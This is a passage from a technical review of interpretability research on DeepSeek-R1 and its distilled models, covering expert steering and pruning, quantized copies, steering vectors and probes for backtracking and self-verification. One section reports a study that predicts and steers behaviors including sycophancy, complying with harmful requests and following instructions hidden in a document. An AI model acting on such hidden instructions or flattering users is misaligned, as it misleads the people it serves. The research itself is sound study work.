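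Suppose R1 writes 30 solutions with 300,000 tokens in total, and the marker that opens the reasoning section (x) appears once in each. An expert (y) processes 3,000 of the tokens, including all 30 markers. Then p(y given x) is 1, p(y) is 0.01 and p(x, y) is 0.0001. The expert is 100 times as likely to process the marker as an average token, and its nPMI is log₂ 100 / log₂ 10,000 = 0.5.

The final score is the nPMI for the opening marker minus the values for the closing marker and the word "Alternatively". It is therefore higher for experts tied to starting reasoning than for those tied to ending it or trying another approach. The two highest-scoring experts on AIME 2024 were number 182 in layer 39 and number 126 in layer 29. Whenever the router picked one of them, the team multiplied that expert's weight by 64.

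The table gives R1's accuracy in percent, first for answers generated by always taking the most likely next token, then as an average over 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Test | R1 | Two experts amplified |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, most likely tokens | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, most likely tokens | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2024, 16 samples | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025, 16 samples | 68.5 | 67.7 |

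Each ten-point gain is three problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the team also used the same 30 problems to choose the experts, their number and the multiplier, after trying 45 combinations. AIME 2025 is a fairer test, but the gain there disappeared with sampling. Wang and colleagues suggest that sampling dilutes the effect. It is at least as likely that the single runs were partly luck, since R1's unsteered score on AIME 2025 was five points below its sampled average and its steered score was more than five points above.

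Other results are consistent with this. Amplifying two random experts moved the AIME 2024 score between 63.3% and 76.7%, depending on the multiplier. On AIME 2025, prompting R1 to finish every idea and not give up halfway also produced a score of 73.3%. When the team rescaled the weights of the eight chosen experts to add up to 1 again, amplification did not improve the AIME 2025 score.

This is nevertheless the published experiment on the full R1 that comes closest to studying backtracking. Alongside accuracy, Wang and colleagues reported an "underthinking" score, on which lower values mean more efficient reasoning. Amplifying the experts lowered it from 12.0 to 10.2 on AIME 2024 and from 17.0 to 15.2 on AIME 2025. In one example, unsteered R1 kept switching approaches and abandoned a correct intermediate answer, while the steered version kept it. Amplifying the experts may make R1 switch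 approaches less often, but the score is reported only for the single runs and is not a direct count of backtracking. Wang and colleagues describe the cognitive expert as a hypothetical construct without theoretical support.

### Removing experts

Removing ten specific experts has a much larger effect than amplifying two. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, switched off ten experts whose outputs contained extreme values. R1's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0% on AIME 2024 and from 97.6% to 4.0% on MATH-500, and its answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Switching off ten random experts left the AIME score at 77.7%.

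Five of the ten are shared experts, which process every token, while a random choice almost always picks experts that process only a few percent of tokens. The random control is therefore too weak. Su and colleagues also tried a stricter control, using ten experts in the last layer that produced extreme values too, and R1 did not start repeating itself.

Without these ten experts, R1 also got worse at predicting ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that they store its reasoning. Su and colleagues traced the role of such experts mainly in a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. There, the experts respond strongly to the first token of the text and write huge values into its residual stream. This turns the token into an attention sink, which draws most of the attention in later layers although it carries little meaning. Removing the experts eliminates the sink and changes attention throughout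 the model, which would ruin reasoning along with much else.

A second team, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), found experts that matter mainly for one subject. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, they identified the 128 experts per layer with the highest total routing weights on problems in each of three subjects, mathematics, code and science. They removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one subject. The table shows R1's accuracy in percent.

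| Experts removed | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |

Removing the experts associated with one subject mainly hurt R1's performance on that subject. In the smallest distilled Qwen, reflection vectors learned on mathematics also worked on other subjects. R1 processes those subjects with partly different experts, so a backtracking direction computed from its mathematical reasoning may not work as well on them, and researchers would have to test it on each subject separately.

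Experts can also affect features of R1's reasoning other than its quality, such as its language. In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) turned down ten experts and switched R1's reasoning from English to Chinese on about 10% of their test prompts.

### What the distilled models can't show

A distilled model has no router, so experiments on it can't predict which of R1's experts matter or what happens when one is removed. But both models have a residual stream, so steering vectors, probes and SAEs have direct counterparts in R1, although the vectors themselves don't transfer. The super experts also have a functional counterpart in dense models. When Su and colleagues removed four weights from Llama-3.2-1B, it too produced repetitive text.

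Routing could still make R1 respond differently to steering. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the input to every later router. A small vector may leave the choice of experts unchanged, but a slightly larger one may replace several of them, so the effect could change abruptly. A dense model uses the same weights at every steering strength. Changes in routing are therefore another possible reason for the odd results of oversteering R1, and researchers could check this by recording the chosen experts at each strength.

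Few of the findings from distilled models have had any test in the full R1, as the table shows.

| Finding in distilled models | Published test in the full R1 |
|---|---|
| SAE features linked to backtracking or "Wait" | Goodfire and Olson and colleagues found some, without testing whether they respond only to words |
| Amplifying an SAE feature changes reasoning | Goodfire, for division and quick answers |
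| A steering vector changes how often the model backtracks | None found |
| A vector from the base model also works | None found |
| Noise makes the model write "Wait" | None found; oversteering may be related |
| Probes predict whether an answer is right | None found |
| Probes predict the length of the reasoning | None found |
| "Wait" depends little on the answer before it | None found |

### Compressed copies of R1

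Researchers who can't run the full R1 can shrink it instead of using a distilled model. The simplest way is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested three quantized copies of R1 made by the company Unsloth. The smallest copies use under two bits per weight. The 2.51-bit copy is about 210GB, which fits on a single research server.

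The table compares these copies with the distilled models. The first score is average accuracy on AIME 2024, the logic test FOLIO and a test of reasoning about timelines. The second is the share of exact answers on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts that the model had to recall from memory.

| Model | Reasoning (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full R1 | 83.1 | 17.0 |
| R1 at 2.51 bits | 84.8 | 17.0 |
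| R1 at 1.73 bits | 81.5 | 15.0 |
| R1 at 1.58 bits | 78.7 | 14.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.2 | 2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.2 | 0.0 |

The 2.51-bit copy performed about as well as R1. Its lead is not meaningful, because the team ran R1 and each quantized copy only once, and the difference on AIME is one problem. The two large distilled models also came close on reasoning, so the main reason to prefer a compressed copy is its similarity to R1 rather than its accuracy. It has the same layers, experts and residual stream, and its weights are rounded versions of R1's own, so they reflect all of R1's training, including the final RL stage. Researchers could compute a steering vector in the compressed copy and add it unchanged to the full model, which is impossible with a vector from a distilled model.

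Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, however, ran the compressed R1 only to measure its accuracy. For the mechanistic analysis, they used the distilled 8B Llama and 7B Qwen, the base models of these two, and compressed versions of them. A reader could miss this because the abstract refers to compressed "DeepSeek-R1 models" and to findings that hold for "R1 and non-R1" models.

Their mechanistic results still matter to anyone who plans to use a compressed R1. They adapted the method of Venhoff and colleagues to estimate how much each weight matrix contributes to backtracking and three other behaviors. In both distilled models, one matrix in the last layer's MLP stood out for its estimated importance. Reducing only that matrix to 3 bits in the distilled Llama lowered average accuracy by 16.3 points. A common 4-bit method lowered the matrix's estimated importance for backtracking, but hardly changed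 it for expressing uncertainty or testing examples. Quantization may therefore disturb some behaviors more than others, even when overall accuracy stays about the same.

Whether this happens in R1 is unknown, since Unsloth's method works differently and keeps the routers at full precision. Researchers could largely settle the question in one short session with the full model. They could run the same reasoning text through the full model and the compressed copy, compare the activations layer by layer, and count how often the routers choose the same experts. If the two agree closely, researchers could do most of the work on the compressed copy, with a final check on R1.

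Removing experts is another way to shrink R1. Dong and colleagues scored each expert using 25 example problems from a subject and R1's own answers to them, then kept the best half in every layer. These copies averaged 66.6% across eight benchmarks, against 67.2% for the full R1, and fit on one eight-processor server instead of two. With only a quarter of the experts, accuracy was still 72.8% on AIME 2024 but fell from 92.7% to 26.6% on a medical exam. Removing experts also forces tokens that would have gone to them to go to others, which is a drawback for white-box work. A quantized copy is the safer substitute because it keeps all of R1's experts.

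### How teams run the model

The table shows how six teams ran R1. Three of them used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models efficiently.

| Team | How they ran R1 |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | Its own software |
| Olson and colleagues | vLLM on Intel Gaudi 3 accelerators |
| Wang and colleagues | vLLM on 16 H20 processors |
| Dahlke and colleagues | Modified vLLM on 8 H100 NVL processors |
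| Dong and colleagues | 16 H800 processors, or 8 after removing at least half the experts |
| Zhang, Kwek and colleagues | llama.cpp for the quantized copies, DeepSeek's online service for the full model |

Dahlke and colleagues needed only one server because each of its processors has 94GB of memory instead of the more common 80GB. The online service that Zhang, Kwek and colleagues used returns only text, so it can't be used for white-box work.

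Researchers had difficulty with software as well as memory. vLLM is fast partly because it doesn't stop to expose a model's activations, so researchers who wanted to read or change them had to modify vLLM or write their own software. In November 2026, IBM released a plug-in that removes much of this work. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it records activations in chosen layers or adds steering vectors to them while vLLM runs, slowing generation only slightly. Users can change the vector, layer and strength with each request. This would be useful with R1, because researchers could try many settings without reloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

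Ko and colleagues don't report a test on R1. Their plug-in also has no built-in way to record which experts a router picks, so researchers would have to add one. But it can already collect activations and add a vector, the two operations a backtracking experiment needs. Goodfire's experience suggests starting the steering only after R1's "Okay, so…" opening and testing many closely spaced strengths, because steering too strongly could leave R1's behavior unchanged and look like a negative result.

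## Distilled and RL-trained reasoning models compared from the inside

Few teams can work inside the full R1, so some of the evidence about it must come from comparing smaller models that were trained differently. In the largest comparison so far, distilled and RL-trained models differed a great deal inside, which makes the distilled R1 models' lack of RL more of a concern. But R1 itself was trained with both supervised fine-tuning, as the distilled models were, and RL, and the one model in that comparison with a similar mixture was closer to the distilled group.

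### Making a base model reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether a reasoning model learns new ways to reason or learns when to use ones its base model already has. They kept the base model's weights fixed, changed its activations at selected moments, and measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage the base model gained. The current version, for ICML 2026, covers nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model.

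They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into categories. The model answered 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and they averaged its activations over each of the 430,122 sentences it wrote. They then trained an SAE on these averages. SAEs usually have tens of thousands of features, but this one had 5 to 50, with at most three active per sentence, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of sentence. A language model gave the features names such as "Arithmetic Computation" and "Problem Restatement". The categories seem fairly stable, since 93% of the features matched on average when they retrained the SAE for one 7B model from five random starting points.

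The next step was to train one steering vector per category. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and the base model read them. At each token, the team checked whether the base model's most likely next token was the one the reasoning model had written. Where it wasn't, they labeled the position with the SAE's most active category, c. They trained the category's vector v, together with a small network that sets the strength α, to make the reasoning model's token more likely:

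h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c

Here h is the base model's activation. With the toy vector (3, 4) from earlier and a strength of 0.5, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 3). The network can set a different strength at every token.

Finally, the team combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where they disagree about the next token, the hybrid looks up the category and adds its vector to the base model's activation. Everywhere else the base model continues unaided. The result is a percentage:

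gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

A high value means that the base model can carry out most of the reasoning if something else selects which step to take and when. The hybrid still needs the reasoning model to make those selections, so it is useful for research but doesn't reduce the compute needed to get a reasoning model.

### Results for nine pairs

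Four of the reasoning models are distilled R1 models (the 1.5B, 14B and 32B Qwens and the 8B Llama). Another four belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, whose developers applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models, much as DeepSeek did to make R1-Zero. The ninth is QwQ-32B, which Venhoff and colleagues now class as a mixture of SFT and RL, though other studies often treat it as an RL-trained model.

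The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the RL-trained models and about 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% average appears to include QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%, and adding QwQ-32B raises this to about 11%, which implies a recovery of roughly 20% for QwQ-32B. Without it, the difference between the groups is slightly larger than 76% versus 11%.

The 32B models give the fairest comparison because they share the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the base model scored 69.4%, the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 78.4%, and the distilled model 97.6%. The hybrid therefore recovered 9.0 of the 28.2 points between the base and distilled models, or about 32%. With the RL-trained 32B model, the recovery was about 94%. At smaller sizes, the distilled and RL-trained models also differ in their base models. For example, the distilled 1.5B Qwen started from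 a mathematics model and the RL-trained one from a general model.

Recovery tends to be higher in larger models. Both of these GSM8K results are above the average for their group. In an earlier version of the study, the team suggested that small models may have less clean steering directions. R1 might therefore do better than the small distilled models, but this is an extrapolation, since R1 is far larger than any model in the study.

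The next table shows how often the hybrids needed steering and what for.

| Reasoning model | Tokens steered, GSM8K (%) | Tokens steered, MATH-500 (%) | Most frequent category on MATH-500 (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15.8 | 12.0 | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.6 | 12.5 | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15.0 | 12.9 | Problem restatement (82%) |
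| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 23.3 | 23.4 | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| ORZ-0.5B | 7.1 | 5.9 | Algebraic manipulation steps (36%) |
| ORZ-1.5B | 8.8 | 4.9 | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| ORZ-7B | 6.9 | 5.9 | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| ORZ-32B | 11.5 | 12.2 | Performing calculations (37%) |
| QwQ-32B | 28.6 | 22.7 | Arithmetic computation steps (27%) |

The hybrids with distilled models steered more tokens and still recovered less. Since a hybrid steers only where its two models disagree, the shares of steered tokens suggest that RL-trained models write text closer to what their base models would have written. This makes sense because RL can only reinforce text the model already produces, while the distilled models learned to copy text from a different family of models. QwQ-32B's results again resemble those of the distilled models.

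The categories also limit what the study can show about backtracking. None of the three most frequent categories for any pair is named for backtracking or checking. "Metacognitive" sentences, in which a model comments on its own thinking, may include some of both. They are among the top three for two distilled models and for QwQ, but for none of the ORZ models. The 76% is therefore mostly about working through calculations in order.

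### Why recovery might be low

Venhoff and colleagues caution that the low recovery may be due to their own optimization, not to distillation teaching the models ways to reason that their base models lack. A better training procedure might find vectors that work, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

The training procedure makes this a serious possibility. The team cut off the reasoning models' solutions at 2,048 tokens when they trained the vectors. DeepSeek's samples for the distilled models average more than twice that length, so the vectors for these models were probably trained mainly on the opening parts of long solutions, where a model restates the problem and plans. This fits the result for the 14B model, where 82% of the steering on MATH-500 went into restating the problem, which is unlikely to help a base model much in solving it.

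Training was also unstable, so the team trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that did best on separate questions. Many of the disagreements with a distilled model may be about style, such as whether to begin a sentence with "Okay" or "So". The training gives those positions the same weight as others in their category, although changing them doesn't improve accuracy.

Rerunning the experiment with full-length solutions would help separate these explanations. If the distilled models' recovery stayed near 10%, it would be more plausible that their base models lack something the distilled models need.

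### How the claim changed

The first version of the study, from October 2025, made a broader claim. Its abstract reports that the hybrid recovers up to 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of tokens, and concludes that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and learn when to use them in later training. The current version gives separate averages for RL-trained and distilled models, and only the averages for RL-trained models offer much support for that conclusion.

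The 91% recovery came from QwQ-32B on MATH-500. The first version described QwQ as trained directly with RL and treated the result as strong evidence about what models learn from RL. QwQ was the only model in the study described this way. The other four reasoning models were distilled from R1, so most of the evidence for a claim about RL came from models trained by imitation. The current version no longer includes QwQ in the RL group and reports a far lower recovery for it.

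Results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K changed as well.

| Version | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Distilled model (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82 |
| Current | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |

Steering added more accuracy in the current version, 9.0 points against 1.8, but the gap grew from 2.2 points to 28.2. Much of that growth is probably due to a change in the prompt. In the first version, the base model got a chain-of-thought prompt, which encourages it to work step by step. In the current version, it gets only the question and the letter "A", so any reasoning has to come from the steering. This is a better test, but the gap now includes the benefit of working step by step. Percentages from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, and the old 82% can't be taken as a result about distilled models.

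The ablations in the first version, run on QwQ-32B and MATH-500 (the best case), show how much the timing and the vectors mattered. The hybrid in that version also had a general "bias" vector, trained on randomly chosen solutions to capture their shared features, such as writing in the first person.

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4 | 0 |
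| Bias vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
| Bias vector and random category vectors | 77.2 | 60 |
| Bias vector and trained vectors, random category | 77.8 | 63 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4 | 100 |

Applying the right vector at the right time added about 7 points, which is a real effect, but nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from the bias vector, which carries no information about when to do what. The base model's score also varied on the same benchmark, from 63.4% in this comparison to 59.4% in the one with the distilled 32B model. In the current version, the team trains only the category vectors and the strength network, so a general push toward the reasoning model's style can no longer come from a separate bias vector. The category vectors could still contain such a push, since each learns from the same kind of text.

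### The same base model and the same data

Distilled R1 models and ORZ models differ in more than their use of RL, including in the questions they trained on. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided this problem by training two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, one with RL and one with SFT on a teacher's solutions.

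They compared the results with crosscoders. For each feature, they measured how much of it belongs to the trained model:

score = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

A feature's size in a model is the length of its direction in that model, so a feature with length 9 in the trained model and 1 in the base model scores 0.9. A shared feature scores about 0.5.

Most features were shared in every case. But after SFT, many features scored above 0.8 and others nearly disappeared from the trained model, while RL produced few of either kind. Features specific to the SFT models appeared early and stayed, whereas those specific to the RL models kept changing until late in training. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

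This result supports the contrast that Venhoff and colleagues found, and it comes from a different method and a fairer comparison. It also suggests that imitation can weaken abilities a model already had. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.6% of questions correctly on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It scored 76.1% after RL on mathematics, but only 30.1% after SFT.

Shi and colleagues then looked for the features responsible for RL's benefits outside mathematics. They amplified a small set of features in the base model and tested it on questions that it had got wrong and the RL model had got right. It answered 12.5% to 55.6% of them correctly, depending on the model and the test. They conclude that the base model already contained the knowledge and lacked only the signal to use it.

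That conclusion needs a stronger control. The questions are multiple-choice and the base model got them all wrong, so any change to the model that alters its answers will make some of them right. On a question with four options, switching at random to another option gives the right answer a third of the time. Several of the gains are about that size or smaller, although a few are clearly larger. Amplifying random features by the same amount would show how much of the gain is specific to the chosen ones.

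Two narrower studies also support this. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), RL on tic-tac-toe changed which features dominated in the middle layers of small models, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines why RL preserves a model's existing circuits better than SFT, though only in the attention heads of one 3B model. The best-replicated finding across these studies is that RL changes a base model less than SFT does. However, all of the models are much smaller than R1, and neither these two studies nor that of Shi and colleagues looked at backtracking specifically.

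### How little RL needs to change

If RL mostly uses what a base model already has, a very small change to the model might be enough. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this by freezing all of a model's weights and using RL to train one steering vector per layer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training (%) | One vector per layer (%) | RL on all weights (%) |
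|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors recovered over 95% of the gain from full training in both models. Part of that gain comes from more consistent output. The scores before training were based on sampled answers. When the models always chose the most likely next token instead, they scored 24.8% and 21.5%.

These results support half of the claim in the title of Venhoff and colleagues' paper, that base models already know how to reason, or at least how to solve these problems. They fit poorly with the other half, that training teaches models *when* to reason, because Sinii and colleagues add the same vectors at every token. Any timing therefore has to come from how the base model's own layers respond to the vectors.

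Training only the last layer's vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap to full training. This vector mainly makes the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. The vector for Qwen's second-to-last layer favored words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and Python comment markers.

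RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced a large gain partly by changing how answers begin, which has little to do with backtracking. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the same base model, and it writes "Wait" constantly. An RL-trained model can therefore differ from a distilled one in which behaviors it relies on, as well as in how far it has moved from its base. The finding is also a reason to treat the 76% above with caution, since a base model with a bare prompt may gain a lot from any push toward an orderly start.

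A vector that works in one model may fail in another, even a closely related one. Sinii and colleagues also moved their vectors between related models with the same dimensions. Vectors trained in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the chat version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. At 7B this fell to 55%, and vectors from the mathematics version made the 7B chat version worse.

### Self-verification after RL

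In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly studied how a model checks its attempts. They used the R1-Zero recipe to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. RL made the model's output so regular that it marked every attempt with "(this works)" or with "not" and the target number. The team could therefore look inside the model at the point where it had to judge an attempt.

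Linear probes predicted from the activations at that moment whether the attempt was right, with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could make the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one. To find the source of this information, the team looked for attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that attend to the target number in the prompt, and found 33 among the model's 576.

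They then took 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and switched heads off whenever it was about to judge an attempt. Without the 33 heads, it almost always failed to recognize a correct solution and kept trying. Switching off just three of them, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect. They used random sets of the same sizes as controls. With different settings, the team found other small sets that also worked, so they describe the three heads as a necessary part of a larger mechanism.

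In this model, the verdict depends on a comparison with the target, whereas the "Wait" that Hu and colleagues traced in the distilled 7B Qwen hardly depended on the answer before it. But the tasks are very different, because a Countdown puzzle, unlike most mathematics problems, states the number that the answer has to match.

The team repeated the experiment in the base model and in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which they call "a general reasoning DeepSeek-R1 model" in their abstract. They put five worked examples in the prompt so that both models would use the same format.

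| Model | Training | Heads switched off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown model | RL | 3 of 576 | Almost always fails to accept a correct solution |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base model | 33 of 576 | Nearly as strong, counting partial failures |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base model | 3 of 576 | Weaker |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 351 of 1,920 | Usually rejects the solution, then corrects itself |

The base model already used similar heads for checking, and Lee and colleagues suggest that RL strengthened this mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. This is consistent with other evidence that RL builds on what the base model already has.

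The distilled model was harder to disrupt. Even with 18% of its attention heads turned off as it judged a solution, it usually recovered. It would first reject a correct solution and then write something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This is one of the few clear cases in which a distilled model writes "Wait" after a real mistake and then corrects it. The mistake was visible in the text, though, because the model had just written the target number and then denied that it was the target. The example doesn't show whether a distilled model would also detect an error that isn't visible in the text.

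It is also unclear whether RL caused the difference between the two reasoning models. The Countdown model is much smaller and was trained on a single puzzle, which would be enough to explain why three heads sufficed. A 14B model that DeepSeek trained on many subjects might have used more heads for checking whether it was trained by distillation or RL.

The team needed a probe to find the relevant weights in the distilled model, so they converted the one from their 3B model using similarities between the two models' token embeddings (the input vectors that represent individual tokens). Researchers can therefore sometimes transfer directions between models of different sizes without a large set of paired activations. This may be useful for work on R1, but both of these models are Qwens with the same vocabulary, and R1 has a different one.

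### Predicting behavior in four models

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same methods to four models with different training: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's mixture-of-experts model. It studied six behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document, but not backtracking.

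They first measured how likely each behavior was at every point in the reasoning. They cut a response after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times, and counted how often the behavior appeared. Small differences in wording could matter. For one harmful request, the distilled Llama had a 70% chance of complying after a first sentence that began with "Okay" and a 40% chance after one that began with "Alright".

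The team then trained linear probes to predict this probability from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, exceeding 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. They worked in all four models, so this kind of result carries over from a distilled model to models trained differently, including a mixture-of-experts model. A similar probe would probably work in R1.

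Probes trained only on finished answers were much worse at predicting the model's eventual behavior while it was still reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past behavior differently from future behavior. This resembles Ward and colleagues' finding that activations from before the "Wait" gave the best steering vectors for backtracking.

Steering replicated less well. The team built difference-of-means vectors from the final answers and added them during generation. This changed all six behaviors in the distilled Llama, but often made its answers incoherent. In gpt-oss-20b it failed for refusal, hidden instructions and wealth seeking, where it ruined almost every output. It failed for one behavior in QwQ-32B. Yamaguchi and colleagues had some success with refusal in gpt-oss-20b, but they removed a direction instead of adding one, and computed it differently.

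The failures matter for R1 because gpt-oss-20b is the only one of the four that, like R1, is a mixture-of-experts model. They don't show that this architecture causes the problem, since the models also differ in size, training data and developer. But successfully steering a distilled Llama with a vector is poor evidence that the same method will work in R1. If a first attempt in R1 failed, that would also be weak evidence that R1 has no such direction.

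As an alternative, the team generated several candidates for each sentence and kept the one that a probe rated best. This shifted every behavior in all four models and rarely damaged the output. It could also work for backtracking. A probe could estimate how likely R1 is to change its approach in the next few sentences, and researchers could use those estimates to choose between candidate sentences without changing R1's activations.

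### Which group R1 belongs to

R1 doesn't fit into either group, because it is Dev3 with a final stage of RL. Dev3 had the same kind of training as the distilled models, and R1-Zero had the same kind as the ORZ models.

QwQ-32B is the closest match to R1 in the nine-pair study because it was also trained with both SFT and RL. Its recovery of roughly 20% and its high share of steered tokens put it near the distilled models. If R1 resembles QwQ, results from distilled models may be a better guide to R1 than results from ORZ models, even though R1 is known for its RL. But QwQ is only one model, and its developers may have combined SFT and RL differently than DeepSeek did.

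R1 might be closer than QwQ to the RL-trained group. One reason is that V3-Base learned from reasoning samples generated by a model derived from it, so SFT may have changed V3-Base less than it changed Qwen and Llama.

The second is that RL came last. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work in which RL partly repaired the damage from earlier SFT. In one account, SFT breaks up a network of connected reasoning concepts and RL reconnects it. However, R1's final RL stage was fairly short and partly trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may not have repaired much.

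R1 is probably somewhere between the two groups, but the evidence is too thin to say which it is closer to. That may also depend on the behavior. R1's reflective style came partly from training on edited examples, which it shares with the distilled models, while any link between "Wait" and actual errors could come more from RL.

Researchers could test directly whether R1 resembles the distilled models or the RL-trained ones. The full hybrid experiment would require running V3-Base and R1 side by side, which takes over 1.3 terabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter. Another test needs far less memory because it uses only V3-Base. Researchers would run V3-Base on solutions written by R1 and by R1-Zero, and count how often its most likely next token differs from the one in the text. They would repeat this for the distilled and ORZ models, using each model's own base model. If V3-Base's predictions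 differed from R1's text about as rarely as from R1-Zero's, R1 would belong with the RL-trained models on this measure. If they differed from R1's text far more often, the large round of SFT would have had a lasting effect, as it did on the distilled models.

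## Comparing teachers with the students distilled from them

Several teams have compared the full R1 with its distilled models, but only by the text the models generate. On average, the distilled models devote about the same share of their reasoning to checking as R1 does, but they differ more from R1 in which problems they reason about most. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the models' activations, so the evidence about internals comes from other teachers and students, all far smaller than R1. In those pairs, a student could behave like its teacher and still differ from it internally.

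### How the full R1 re-examines its work

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of how R1 itself reasons. The team ran the 671-billion-parameter model through an online service. R1 usually restates the problem and then works through to a first answer, in what the paper calls the "bloom" cycle. It then reconsiders something from that first attempt in each of the "reconstruction" cycles that follow. GPT-4o labeled 400 solutions with this scheme, 100 from each of four tasks, and the team inspected the labels.

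R1 spent about the same time restating the problem in every task, but the amount of reconstruction varied much more. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and a longer reconstruction came roughly every five cycles, though with a lot of variation. R1 typically tried a new approach in the long reconstructions, while in the short ones it either quickly gave up a new idea or went back over an old one, which the team calls rumination.

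One example problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 found the correct answer, 720, in its first cycle. It then tried a different method, got 240, and kept comparing the two. By the twentieth cycle it had a third answer, 480.

R1 ruminated more on harder mathematics problems, as measured by how often it repeated the same five-word sequences. Marjanović and colleagues doubt that R1 is really monitoring its progress, because it keeps re-examining points it has just checked with confidence. R1's final RL stage evidently did not remove this pointless rechecking, so a lack of RL alone does not explain the same habit in the distilled models.

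### Matching counts in the distilled models

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) report the most closely matched counts for R1 and its students in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They gave 15 models the same 100 competition-level mathematics problems and had GPT-5 assign every sentence of the responses to one of eight categories, including exploring (trying possible approaches), verifying (checking a result) and monitoring (commenting on progress or confusion). GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86% of sentences in a test set. The table shows the share of tokens in three categories.

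| Model | Exploring (%) | Verifying (%) | Monitoring (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 9,897 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.2 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 8,831 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.9 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 9,598 |
| QwQ-32B | 14.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 12,504 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 700 |

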